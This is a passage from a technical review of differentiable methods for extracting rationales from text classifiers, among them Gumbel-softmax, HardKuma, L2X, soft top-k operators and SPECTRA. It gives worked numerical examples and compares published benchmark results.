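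The soft mask reduces noise because each token gets its own signal. REINFORCE multiplies every token's term by the loss for the whole mask, whereas backpropagation through the soft mask multiplies $\partial \tilde m/\partial s$ by the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's own mask entry. In the earlier example with 100 minor words, REINFORCE needed about 2,600 draws to bring the standard error for one of those words down to the size of its derivative. A soft mask at a temperature of 0.1 needs about six, provided that the words' effects are additive.

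### High and low temperatures

Suppose "dull" has an inclusion probability of 0.5, so its logit is 0. The table shows its soft mask for two noise draws, 0.6 and 0.05, and the mean and standard deviation of the derivative over all possible draws.

| Temperature | Mask (derivative), noise 0.6 | Mask (derivative), noise 0.05 | Mean derivative | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.51 (0.25) | 0.17 | 0.07 |
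| 0.1 | 0.998 (0.02) | 0.62 (2.35) | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 (about 0) | 0.993 (0.66) | 0.25 | 2.03 |

At a temperature of 1, the derivative is steady, but the mask hardly resembles an on-off choice. For an undecided token, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The gradient is also biased. If the loss falls linearly from 1.2 without "dull" to 0.2 with it, the exact gradient for the hard random choice is −0.25, but the soft mask gives −0.17 on average.

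At a temperature of 0.01, the average derivative is correct, but most draws give a derivative of almost zero and a few give values as high as 25. For this single word, plain REINFORCE, with a standard deviation of 0.35, is less noisy than a soft mask at either of the two lower temperatures. A soft mask at a very low temperature therefore has much of the same problem as hard selection.

Jang and colleagues start training at a high temperature and gradually lower it, stopping above zero. In one of their experiments, a fixed temperature of 1 worked as well. Maddison and colleagues advise against letting the soft values cluster in the middle of the range. For an on-off choice, a temperature of 1 or less keeps the distribution of values from peaking there. The best single temperature they found across several experiments was 2/3, close to the 0.7 that Paranjape and colleagues use throughout.

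Jang and colleagues compared estimators by training a network with two layers of 200 random on-off units each to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. The test loss was 72.0 with REINFORCE, 58.5 with Gumbel-softmax, and 58.9 with MuProp, an unbiased estimator with a more elaborate baseline than REINFORCE. On a second task, generating whole digits, the losses were 112.2, 105.0 and 109.7, in the same order. Gumbel-softmax was clearly better than plain REINFORCE on both tasks, but a better baseline also gave nearly all of that improvement on the first task and part of it on the second.

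### HardKuma: exact zeros and ones

A Gumbel-softmax mask comes close to 0 but never reaches it, so no word ever disappears completely. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, fixed this with HardKuma, which produces exact zeros and ones as well as values in between. The extractor gives each token two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, which set the shape of a Kumaraswamy distribution over the values between 0 and 1. The system then takes three steps from a uniform random number $u$:

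$$k = \big(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}, \qquad t = l + (r - l)\,k, \qquad h = \min(1, \max(0, t)).$$

The first step turns $u$ into a Kumaraswamy sample. The second stretches the range so that it runs from slightly below 0 to slightly above 1. The third clips everything outside the interval to 0 or 1. With $a = b = 0.5$, $l = -0.1$ and $r = 1.1$, three draws give:

| $u$ | Sample $k$ | Stretched $t$ | Mask $h$ | Derivative of $h$ by $t$ |
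| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 | 0 |

With these settings, the mask is exactly 0 in 15.7 per cent of draws, exactly 1 in 20.6 per cent, and between 0 and 1 in the other 63.7 per cent. Only these last draws carry a gradient from the prediction loss to the extractor.

Clipping removes the gradient from over a third of the draws, but the average gradient is still correct because the clipped value $h$ changes continuously with the shape parameters. To get from 0 to 1 or back, $h$ has to pass through the values in between, where its derivative is nonzero. A hard threshold skips those values, so the derivative misses the change. The gradient estimate is unbiased for HardKuma's own loss, which allows fractional masks, but not for the loss with a strictly binary mask.

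The gradient from the prediction loss can still be zero in most draws. If the extractor sets a word's mask to exactly 0 in 99 per cent of draws, that gradient can correct a mistake in only one draw in a hundred.

### Setting the length

Bastings and colleagues penalise the expected length of the rationale instead of the length of each sampled mask. They can compute it without sampling, because the probability of an exact zero has a simple formula:

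$$P(h = 0) = 1 - (1 - c^{a})^{b}, \quad c = \frac{-l}{r - l}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{words kept}] = \sum_t \big(1 - P(h_t = 0)\big).$$

The expected length is a smooth function of the extractor's outputs, so it has a gradient even when a particular draw was clipped. It counts every word with a non-zero mask as one full word, even if the mask is 0.05. A similar formula gives the expected number of switches between keeping and dropping words.

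The developer then chooses a target length, and training raises the penalty weight while the expected length is above the target and lowers it while the expected length is below. Bastings and colleagues tried the same method with the REINFORCE system, but training became unstable and the system sometimes selected every word.

At test time, each token gets the most probable of the three outcomes instead of a random draw. If that outcome is "in between", the token's weight is the mean of the Kumaraswamy distribution. The token in the example would enter the predictor at 0.53 of its strength. The final rationale can therefore contain fractional weights that someone who sees only the highlighted words wouldn't know about.

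### Beer reviews and SST in 2019

Bastings and colleagues repeated Lei and colleagues' beer-review test with recurrent networks. The percentage in each heading is the share of the text that HardKuma selected, and the other methods selected almost the same share.

| Method | Appearance (13%), % precision | Smell (7%), % precision | Palate (7%), % precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE, original | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
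| REINFORCE, rebuilt | 94.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

The gain on palate is large. The other two gains are small enough that variation between training runs, which the comparison leaves out, could matter. HardKuma also predicted the ratings more accurately from short rationales, but this advantage shrank as the rationales grew longer.

On SST with five classes, from very negative to very positive, HardKuma reached 45.8 per cent test accuracy while keeping about 40 per cent of the words. The REINFORCE system reached 42.2 per cent, and a model given the full text reached 47.4 per cent. When both systems kept about a quarter of the words, HardKuma dropped a larger share of the words that annotators had rated neutral. These results made HardKuma a strong alternative to REINFORCE in 2019, though it did badly when Jain and colleagues rebuilt it on BERT to compare it with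 FRESH.

### Dropped words that the predictor can still read

With a Gumbel-softmax mask, a word can count as dropped and still influence the prediction. If the mask for "dull" is 0.05, the predictor receives the word's embedding at a twentieth of its normal size. The embedding still points in the same direction, and the predictor can learn to amplify it.

This would happen often at common settings. At a temperature of 0.7, a word with an inclusion probability of 10 per cent has a soft mask above 0.5 in 10 per cent of draws, as it should, but a mask between 0.05 and 0.5 in another 37 per cent. In those draws, rounding the mask would mark the word as absent, although the predictor still receives a scaled-down version of it.

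A soft mask can also be applied by blending embeddings instead of multiplying them. Carton and colleagues blend each word's embedding with that of BERT's mask symbol, so a word with a mask of 0.05 enters as 5 per cent itself and 95 per cent mask symbol. This gives the predictor a more familiar input than a shrunken vector, but it doesn't hide the word. They mention that jointly trained models can leak information from extractor to predictor, but don't measure how much passes through fractional weights. Their most accurate models, which also learn from human rationales, tag each word as important or unimportant but let the predictor read all of them. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a weak guarantee that the prediction depends on the important words.

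Using a hard mask at test time stops dropped words from affecting the prediction. But a predictor that learned to use words with small mask weights loses them, and it receives the selected words at full weight, which may have been rare in training. The developer can therefore choose between a soft mask, whose rationale leaves out some of the words the predictor used, and a hard mask, which tests the predictor on inputs unlike those it trained on.

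### Soft in training, top π% at test time

Paranjape and colleagues use an extractor that gives each sentence a probability $p_j$, and they train it with soft samples. At test time, the system applies a hard mask that keeps the $\pi$ per cent of sentences with the highest probabilities. This top-k% selection needs no gradient because training is over.

The loss comes from the information bottleneck, the idea that a good summary keeps what is informative about the label and as little else as possible:

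$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid m \odot x)\big] + \beta \sum_j \Big[\, p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{\pi} + (1 - p_j) \ln \frac{1 - p_j}{1 - \pi} \Big].$$

The first term is the prediction loss on the masked text. The second measures how far each sentence's probability is from $\pi$, the share of the text that the rationale should contain. With $\pi = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.2 adds nothing to the loss, certain exclusion adds 0.22 and certain inclusion adds 1.61. The extractor should therefore become confident about a sentence only if doing so clearly helps the prediction.

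Rationales stay short because $\pi$ is set low, not because of the information bottleneck itself. Paranjape and colleagues point out that the pattern of a mask that keeps everything also reveals nothing about the text. When they learned $\pi$ during training, the system kept 98 per cent of the sentences in film reviews until they added a separate penalty on $\pi$.

The main comparison is with a length penalty that stops applying once the rationale is shorter than the target. Both versions use BERT and the same Gumbel-softmax mask, so the comparison tests the loss, not the relaxation. The figures are averages over five runs. Agreement is the token-level F1 score against the gold rationale. FEVER is a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia.

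| Dataset | Target share | Task F1, full text | Task F1, length penalty | Task F1, bottleneck | Agreement, length penalty | Agreement, bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER | 20% | 89.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| MultiRC | 25% | 66.8 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 21.7 | 24.9 |
| Movies | 40% | 91.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 22.8 | 27.5 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 65.6 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 10.7 | 12.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 52.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 5.1 | 6.9 |

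The bottleneck version is better on every dataset, mostly by small margins, and comes much closer to the target length. On BoolQ, its sampled masks kept 22 per cent of the sentences on average, while the length-penalty version's masks kept 4 per cent. At test time, both predictors receive the top 20 per cent, so the length-penalty predictor gets five times as much text as it trained on. This mismatch may explain some of the bottleneck's lead.

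A version without any length term also suggests that the mismatch between training and test masks lowers scores. Nothing in its training pushed the masks to be short, and under the same test-time rule it scored two to six points below the bottleneck version. But no run used soft masks at test time, so it's unclear how much of the bottleneck version's own gap to the full-text model (0.4 to 7 points) comes from hardening the mask and how much from using less of the text.

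Agreement with human rationales is weak in absolute terms. Marking the whole text as the rationale scores higher on Movies and MultiRC (35.1 and 29.1). On some datasets, adding gold rationales for a quarter of the training examples helped far more than the choice of length term. Agreement on MultiRC rose from 24.9 to 54.0, and the task score rose to 66.4, almost that of the full-text model, but agreement on Movies barely changed.

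Paranjape and colleagues also tried the method on words instead of sentences. The bottleneck version again beat the length penalty by about one and a half points on both Movies and MultiRC. Replacing the Gumbel-softmax with the Kumaraswamy distribution raised the task score by 1.9 points on Movies and 0.9 on FEVER, with almost no change in agreement. The gain on Movies is doubtful because the paper reports two validation scores for the Gumbel-softmax version, 81.5 in this comparison and 86.5 elsewhere.

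### Self-training without sampling

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) also removes the random draw. It starts from a three-network design in which a selector picks words, a predictor classifies the text from those words, and a third network tries to classify it from the remaining words. The selector learns to help the predictor and to leave the third network nothing useful. The paper uses one Transformer for all three jobs.

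In a single pass over the full text, the model predicts the class and produces a separate mask for every possible class. For each class, it gives word $i$ a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$. The mask for word $j$ combines the influence of all the words around it:

$$m_j = \operatorname{sig}\!\Big(\sum_i w_i \, e^{-d(i,j)^2/\sigma_i}\Big),$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the two words. If "dull" has a weight of 3 and a width of 3, it adds 3 to its own sum, 2.1 to that of "truly", 0.8 to that of "is" and 0.15 to that of "plot". Neighbouring words therefore get similar masks, and the rationale tends to consist of phrases, as human ones do.

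The system then makes two altered copies of the text by blending each word's embedding with an uninformative one, such as the symbol that fills up short inputs:

$$x^{c} = m \cdot x + (1 - m) \cdot b, \qquad \bar x^{c} = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot b.$$

The method feeds both copies, $x^c$ and $\bar x^c$, back into the same model. One loss rewards masks for which the model predicts the true class from $x^c$. The other penalises masks for which the model gives the true class more than a small probability on $\bar x^c$. Further penalties keep the masks sparse and the widths near a set value.

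Brinner and Zarrieß fix the model's parameters during the pass over the altered copies to keep the loss from changing the classifier to suit the mask, which the faithfulness loss does in UNIREX's shared encoder. Because the mask is soft, the gradient can run back through the fixed parameters to the mask, and from there into the first pass, which produced it. The loss can therefore change the mask to suit the classifier. The separation isn't perfect, because the masks and the predictions share parameters, but no loss directly rewards the classifier for fitting its own rationales.

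They tested the system on film reviews and on INAS, a set of 954 scientific titles and abstracts labelled by which of ten hypotheses about invasive species they address. Each cell gives the film review result first, then the INAS result. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve. Shapley sampling is an attribution method that removes words in many random orders.

| Method | Classification F1 | Agreement | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
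| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-training | 0.975 / 0.777 | 0.567 / 0.445 | 0.851 / 0.697 | −0.029 / 0.088 |
| Selector and predictor | 0.930 / 0.753 | 0.516 / 0.272 | 0.210 / 0.367 | −0.024 / −0.052 |
| Three networks | 0.955 / 0.703 | 0.458 / 0.287 | 0.354 / 0.472 | 0.003 / 0.017 |
| Ordinary classifier, Shapley sampling | 0.965 / 0.776 | 0.442 / 0.309 | 0.827 / 0.587 | −0.029 / −0.012 |
| Extractor trained on gold rationales | 0.980 / 0.730 | 0.670 / 0.557 | 0.638 / 0.396 | 0.001 / 0.005 |

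The clearest benefit is that classification doesn't suffer, because the classifier trains on and reads the full text. For the same reason, the soft mask can't leak dropped words into the prediction, and hardening the mask at test time can't lower accuracy. However, the prediction may depend on any word in the text, so this approach loses the guarantee of select-predict pipelines that only the selected words affect the prediction. Each explanation takes one pass per text, compared with hundreds for Shapley sampling, although training takes longer.

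The faithfulness scores need more caution because comprehensiveness is close to one of the losses that trained the masks. The classifier also never learned to handle blended texts, and Hase and colleagues found that high scores are easier to reach on unfamiliar inputs. Brinner and Zarrieß recognise that optimising an input against a network can produce meaningless artefacts. They argue that these differ from text to text, so a model trained on many texts mostly learns the patterns that recur.

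They have some evidence for this. Their earlier method optimised a mask for each text separately and reached an agreement of 0.428 on film reviews. A network trained to imitate those masks reached 0.565, so learning from many texts seems to have removed some of the noise. These scores measure plausibility, however, and the classifier could still respond oddly to blended inputs. On INAS, the self-trained system has worse sufficiency than every other method in the table, which suggests that its top-ranked words are not always enough for a correct prediction.

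The agreement figures also partly depend on human annotations. Brinner and Zarrieß didn't use gold rationales in the loss, but they used agreement with annotators on validation texts to decide which version of the model to keep. Their system differs from the others in several ways at once (a single model, a mask for each class, a preference for phrases and no sampling), so the results don't show how much the differentiable mask contributes by itself. The mask doesn't fix the number of words, because its penalties act on the average mask value. Someone who wants a rationale of exactly ten words still has to rank the words after training and keep the top ten.

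## L2X and SPECTRA: soft selection of a fixed number of tokens

HardKuma and Gumbel-softmax make a separate soft choice for each token, so they don't fix the number of tokens in the rationale. If an extractor keeps each of 100 tokens with probability 0.2, it keeps 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so rationales of 14 or 26 tokens are common. Because the choices are independent, raising the score of "dull" also makes it more likely to be kept without making "truly" any less likely, even though a budget of two tokens can't include all three of "plot", "truly" and "dull".

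A soft top-k operator takes all the scores at once and returns one soft mask for the whole text. Zhu and colleagues require, among other things, that every entry lie between 0 and 1, that the entries sum to the budget $k$, and that a token with a higher score never get a lower entry. As the temperature falls towards zero, the soft mask must also approach the hard one. Applying the logistic function to each score gives the right range and order, but the sum then depends on the scores. The constructions below differ mainly in how they control the sum.

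### L2X: the maximum of k draws

An early attempt came from Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*. Their system, L2X, explains a classifier that already exists and stays fixed. An explainer network selects $k$ tokens, and a second network, $q$, tries to reproduce the classifier's output from them. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid V \odot x)\Big],$$

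where $P(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $y$ and $V$ is the soft mask. Up to a constant, this is a lower bound on the mutual information between the selected words and the classifier's output. The method needs no labels or gold rationales.

To build $V$, L2X uses a Gumbel-softmax over the whole text. It adds Gumbel noise to every score and applies a softmax at a temperature of 0.1, which gives a vector that sums to 1 and has most of its weight on one token. It does this $k$ times independently and takes the largest value for each token:

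$$V_t = \max_{j = 1, \dots, k} C^{\,j}_t .$$

If two draws select different tokens, $V$ is close to 1 for both. If they select the same token, the maximum there is still about 1, so the mask sums to about 1 instead of 2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme selects "at most k features".

Repeats are common. With the scores of "the plot is truly dull" as logits, two draws pick the same word 22 per cent of the time. The problem gets worse as the explainer improves. If it has learned that exactly ten words matter and gives each a probability of 0.1, ten draws cover only 6.5 different words on average, so the second network rarely receives the complete rationale during training. After training, L2X keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest scores, so the mask has exactly $k$ tokens, which is more than the second network usually received in training.

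L2X still worked well on IMDB film reviews, which average 231 words. When Chen and colleagues gave the original classifier only the ten selected words, it made the same prediction as on the full review 90.8 per cent of the time. Crowd workers who saw the ten words agreed with the classifier on 84.4 per cent of 500 reviews, about as often as people who read the whole review (83.3 per cent). The first test uses the original classifier rather than the jointly trained $q$, so a private code between L2X's two networks wouldn't directly raise the score. However, the classifier had not been trained on ten-word fragments.

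### Drawing without repeats

*Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (Xie and Ermon, 2019) prevents repeats by drawing the tokens without replacement. Each token has a positive weight, and each draw picks one of the remaining tokens with probability proportional to its weight. Adding Gumbel noise once to the logarithm of every weight, then keeping the tokens with the $k$ highest results, produces exactly this distribution. The randomness is now in the noise, so only the top-$k$ step needs a smooth substitute.

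For that step they use a chain of $k$ softmaxes. Let $\alpha^1$ be the noisy scores. Then, for $j = 1, \dots, k$,

$$p^{\,j} = \operatorname{softmax}(\alpha^{\,j}/\tau), \qquad \alpha^{\,j+1} = \alpha^{\,j} + \ln(1 - p^{\,j}), \qquad m = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p^{\,j}.$$

If the first softmax gives a token a weight $p$ close to 1, $\ln(1 - p)$ is a large negative number and the token gets almost no weight in the next round. If $p$ is close to 0, the token's score hardly changes. Each softmax sums to 1, so the mask sums to $k$.

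In the running example, at a temperature of 0.2 and without noise, the first softmax puts 0.64 on "plot" and 0.23 on "truly". The second puts 0.03 on "plot", 0.39 on "truly" and 0.35 on "dull". The mask is the sum of the two: 0.08, 0.66, 0.20, 0.62 and 0.43.

The chain doesn't always preserve the order of the scores or keep every mask entry at or below 1. Xie and Ermon prove that it preserves the order at temperatures of 1 or more, but show that it can fail to do so at lower temperatures. For two items with scores of 1 and 2, a budget of two and a temperature of 0.4, the mask is 1.05 and 0.95, so the lower-scoring item gets the higher entry, and that entry exceeds 1. Raising the temperature to 1 corrects the order but doesn't fix the excess. The entries become 0.77 and 1.23, so the higher-scoring item enters the predictor at 123 per cent of its strength.

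The distribution is also limited because the sampler has only one weight per token, while a text of $n$ tokens has $\binom{n}{k}$ possible rationales of length $k$. If "not" and "good" are useful only together, the sampler can favor the pair only by raising both weights.

Xie and Ermon put their sampler into L2X and left the rest unchanged. Agreement with the classifier's original prediction rose from 90.7 to 91.7 per cent for ten-word selections, which is a small gain but larger than the reported uncertainty. For sentence selections it rose from 82.9 to 83.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues selected one sentence per review. The two samplers are identical for a single draw, so if Xie and Ermon also selected one sentence, the 0.3-point difference is noise.

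They also show a case where L2X left out words of the six-word review "read the book forget the movie", although its budget was ten. The classifier's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. Repeated draws don't fully explain the omission if L2X took the ten highest-scoring positions, as it usually does after training. L2X pads every review to 400 positions, so in that case some padding must have scored higher than real words.

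The chain of softmaxes takes time proportional to $nk$, and the softmaxes must run one after another. This isn't a problem when $k$ is tiny. *Reservoir of Importance* (Dinh, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses the same chain to prune language models, for instance by keeping two of every four weights. To choose four weights out of eight, the chain needs only eight parameters, while an earlier method needed 70 because it learned a separate one for every possible pattern. But selecting a 46-word rationale from a 231-word review takes 46 softmaxes in a row.

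### One cut-off for all tokens

A simpler construction moves a common cut-off until the mask has the right total. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-focused Sparse Tangent Portfolio Optimization*, use it to choose a fixed number of shares for an investment portfolio. With a temperature $\tau$, the mask is

$$m_t = \operatorname{sig}\!\Big(\frac{s_t - \theta}{\tau}\Big), \qquad \text{with } \theta \text{ chosen so that } \sum_t m_t = k.$$

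Raising $\theta$ lowers every mask entry, so exactly one value of $\theta$ gives the right sum. Bisection finds it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. For "the plot is truly dull" at a temperature of 0.2, the cut-off $\theta$ is about 0.62 and the mask is 0.07, 0.80, 0.17, 0.60 and 0.36.

The gradient has to take into account that the cut-off moves when a score changes. Jeon and colleagues get this effect by differentiating the condition that the entries sum to $k$. Write $g_t$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the mask entry, and $v_t = m_t(1 - m_t)$. Then

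$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t} = \frac{v_t}{\tau}\,\big(g_t - \bar g\big), \qquad \bar g = \frac{\sum_j v_j g_j}{\sum_j v_j}.$$

Each token's derivative is measured against a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights are largest for tokens near the cut-off. If the mask derivatives are the same as under hard selection, the result is:

| Token | Score | Soft mask | Loss by mask entry | Loss by score |
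| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0 | +0.03 |
| plot | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0 | +0.08 |
| is | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0 | +0.08 |
| truly | 0.7 | 0.60 | +0.2 | +0.37 |
| dull | 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.6 | −0.56 |

"Dull" now gets a gradient that raises its score. With a learning rate of 0.1 and constant mask derivatives, it overtakes "truly" at the third step. The other words get small positive derivatives because the budget is fixed, so raising their scores takes mask weight from "dull". The derivatives in the last column add up to zero because raising all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the mask.

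The derivative for "dull" shrinks in magnitude from −0.56 at a temperature of 0.2 to −0.13 at 0.02 and −0.002 at 0.01, so a nearly hard mask is again nearly impossible to train.

High temperatures have a less obvious drawback, because the budget limits the total weight of the mask but not the number of words that the predictor can partly read. Adding a hundred filler words with a score of 0.3 to the example raises the cut-off to 1.13. Each filler word gets only 0.016, but together they take 1.6 of the 2 units and leave "plot" with 0.24. The predictor then receives the entire text at low weights, even though the mask still sums to two.

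### Optimal transport and a faster cut-off

Another family of operators treats selection as a transport problem. Each of the $n$ tokens has one unit of weight to send to two bins, a "kept" bin with room for $k$ units and a "dropped" bin with room for $n - k$. Sending token $t$'s unit to the kept bin adds $s_t$ to the objective, and sending it to the dropped bin adds nothing. The plan that maximizes the objective sends whole units and is the hard top-k mask. Adding an entropy term, which favors spreading the weight, makes every token split its unit between the bins, and the share in the kept bin is the soft mask.

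With these payoffs and a bonus of strength $\tau$, the best plan is exactly the logistic mask with a common cut-off. Transport methods typically compute it differently, using Sinkhorn's algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the plan until both bins hold the right amount. The transport view is more useful for choosing pairs, such as matching words in one sentence to words in another, because each word can then have its own limit.

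In October 2025, Zhu and colleagues published DFTopK, which sets the cut-off at the midpoint between the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th highest scores instead of searching for it. In the example this is $(0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6$, which gives a mask of 0.08, 0.82, 0.18, 0.62 and 0.38. The entries sum to 2.08, so the mask meets the budget only approximately. A selection algorithm finds the two scores without sorting, in time proportional to $n$ on average. LapSum, a slightly older operator that meets the budget exactly, must first sort the scores, which takes time proportional to $n \log n$.

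The approximation can be poor. With the hundred filler words, the midpoint is still 0.6 and each filler word gets 0.18, so the mask sums to about 20 instead of 2. Lowering the temperature fixes this but weakens the gradient for words far from the cut-off.

Zhu and colleagues tested DFTopK on recommendation and advertising. On RecFlow, a public recommendation dataset, DFTopK recovered 40.4 per cent of the relevant items and LapSum recovered 39.2 per cent, with one run per method. One forward and backward pass over 1,000 items on a graphics processor took 3.9 milliseconds with DFTopK and 6.0 with LapSum. But DFTopK took 3.6 milliseconds for just five items, so most of the time at these lengths is fixed overhead. Zhu and colleagues didn't test it on rationale extraction, where the speed would help little with texts of a few hundred tokens.

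### SPECTRA: a budget with exact zeros

The rationale extractor that uses these ideas most directly is SPECTRA. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, wanted a select-predict pipeline that trains end to end without random sampling and still respects a budget. The extractor's scores enter a small optimisation problem, and the solution is the mask. Apart from a bonus for neighbouring words, the problem is

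$$\hat m = \underset{m \in [0,1]^n}{\operatorname{argmax}} \;\; \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_t s_t m_t - \frac{1}{2}\sum_t m_t^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t m_t \le B.$$

Without the squared term, this problem has the same solution as hard selection whenever at least $B$ scores are positive, because giving a whole unit to each of the $B$ highest scores maximizes the total. The squared term makes the last part of each unit worth less than the first, so two tokens with similar scores share the budget, and the solution changes continuously with the scores.

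The constraint says "at most $B$", so a token with a negative score stays out even if there is room. When the budget is fully used, the solution again has a common cut-off, but with a straight line in place of the logistic curve:

$$\hat m_t = \min\!\Big(1, \max\!\Big(0, \frac{s_t - \theta}{\tau}\Big)\Big).$$

At a temperature of 0.4, the running example has a cut-off of 0.4 and a mask of 0, 1, 0, 0.75 and 0.25. This mask is a mixture of two hard rationales, 75 per cent "plot truly" and 25 per cent "plot dull". Adding the hundred filler words would not change the mask, because their score of 0.3 is below the cut-off and gives each an entry of exactly zero.

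The gradient comes from differentiating this solution. As long as no token's mask value reaches or leaves 0 or 1, a small change in the scores affects only the values strictly between them, and the total of those values stays the same. With the same mask derivatives as before, the gradient is +1 for "truly", −1 for "dull" and 0 for the other words.

Exact zeros bring back part of the original problem, since a word that scores well below the cut-off gets no gradient, however useful it would be. In the example, the scores of "truly" and "dull" differ by 0.2, so at any temperature below 0.2 the mask is exactly 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the whole gradient is zero. Guerreiro and Martins trained at temperatures of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, so SPECTRA can learn only from texts in which some scores lie close to the cut-off. Such scores are likely early in training, before the extractor has learned to separate the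 tokens. At test time they lower the temperature to 0.001, which makes the mask almost always hard.

The full problem also includes a small bonus for keeping two neighbouring words, which favours phrases. A word's value then depends on whether its neighbours are kept, so the best hard mask is no longer just the top $k$. SPECTRA finds this mask with the Viterbi algorithm, which goes through the text word by word and records the best choice so far. SPECTRA's version also records how much of the budget has been used, so the running time grows with $n$ times $B$. LP-SparseMAP, a general method, uses this hard solver to compute the soft solution.

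### How SPECTRA compares with sampled masks

Guerreiro and Martins compared SPECTRA with sampled-mask extractors, all built on the same kind of recurrent network. They also included sparsemax, a variant of softmax that produces exact zeros. Sparsemax needs no sampling, but its weights always sum to 1 and it can't control the number of words selected. The budget was 20 per cent of the text on SST, AGNews and IMDB, 15 per cent on Hotels (reviews judged for location) and 10 per cent on the beer reviews. The table gives means over five runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

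| Method | Task F1, SST | Task F1, AGNews | Task F1, IMDB | Task F1, Hotels | Agreement, beer | Agreement, Hotels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE, top k | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.92 (0.92–0.92) | 0.84 (0.72–0.88) | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) | 0.16 (0.12–0.30) |
| Gumbel-softmax, top k | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) | 0.78 (0.73–0.84) | 0.74 (0.71–0.78) | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.27 (0.14–0.39) | 0.36 (0.27–0.48) |
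| HardKuma | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) | 0.90 (0.87–0.88) | 0.87 (0.90–0.91) | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) |
| Sparsemax | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 0.93 (0.93–0.93) | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) | 0.89 (0.87–0.92) | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 0.17 (0.07–0.31) |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 (0.79–0.81) | 0.92 (0.92–0.93) | 0.90 (0.89–0.90) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) |
| Full text | 0.83 (0.82–0.83) | 0.93 (0.93–0.93) | 0.90 (0.90–0.90) | 0.87 (0.86–0.88) | – | – |

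(Two of HardKuma's means lie outside their own ranges, so the paper must contain a misprint there.)

SPECTRA is reliable, with task scores that vary by at most two points between runs and stay within three points of a full-text model's on every dataset. REINFORCE's scores vary by up to 16 points, and adding a running-average baseline didn't help consistently.

The comparison with REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax doesn't isolate the effect of removing randomness, because only SPECTRA was trained with the budget used at test time. The other two were trained without a budget and had their rationales cut to length afterwards, as in Jain and colleagues' tests of FRESH. This mismatch between training and testing may also explain why Gumbel-softmax did worse than REINFORCE on three of the four classification tasks, even though its gradient is usually less noisy. HardKuma, which is trained toward a target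 length, comes close to SPECTRA on every task.

The budget doesn't seem to improve predictions. Sparsemax has no budget and predicts about as well as SPECTRA, with rationales that average only 2 per cent of the text on IMDB and 3 per cent on Hotels. The budget does give control over rationale length. Without one, fusedmax, a relative of sparsemax that favours runs of words, selected from 14 to 100 per cent of the words on SST, depending on the random seed.

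SPECTRA's average agreement with annotators on beer reviews is the highest by a wide margin, but its best run reached only 0.68, compared with 0.90 for HardKuma's. HardKuma's average is low because some of its runs failed, including one with no overlap. On Hotels, HardKuma also had the higher average. Annotators had marked whole sentences, which puts methods that pick scattered words at a disadvantage. When the sampled-mask systems had to select consecutive words on the beer reviews, REINFORCE rose from 0.19 to 0.35 and Gumbel-softmax from 0.27 to 0.42. SPECTRA tends to skip words like "the" inside the marked sentences, which lowers its agreement without making the rationale worse.

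With a budget of 2 per cent, or about five words of an average review, SPECTRA still scored 0.89 on IMDB in a single run. Reviews often contain a few decisive words, which could explain the score. But SPECTRA trains its extractor and predictor jointly, so the extractor could also learn to signal the label to the predictor through its choice of words, regardless of their meaning. Neither task scores nor agreement with annotators would reveal such a code.

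SPECTRA needs more computation than REINFORCE or HardKuma. One training pass through IMDB took 600 seconds with SPECTRA and 120 with each of the others. On the short sentences of SST, a pass took 20 seconds with SPECTRA, 10 with REINFORCE and 18 with HardKuma. Part of the extra training time may be justified, because Guerreiro and Martins describe tuning the REINFORCE-style systems as cumbersome and found that HardKuma also needed careful tuning on each dataset.

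The same optimisation can select word pairs, and the paper compares this approach with optimal transport for extracting rationales on SNLI. SPECTRA, with at most four matched pairs, reached an F1 score of 0.85. A 2020 system by Swanson, Yu and Lei, which selects exactly four pairs by optimal transport, scored 0.81. Guerreiro and Martins took that figure from the earlier paper, so other differences between the systems may explain part of the gap. In both cases the predictor could also read the premise directly. When it could use only information from the selected pairs, SPECTRA's score fell to 0.82.

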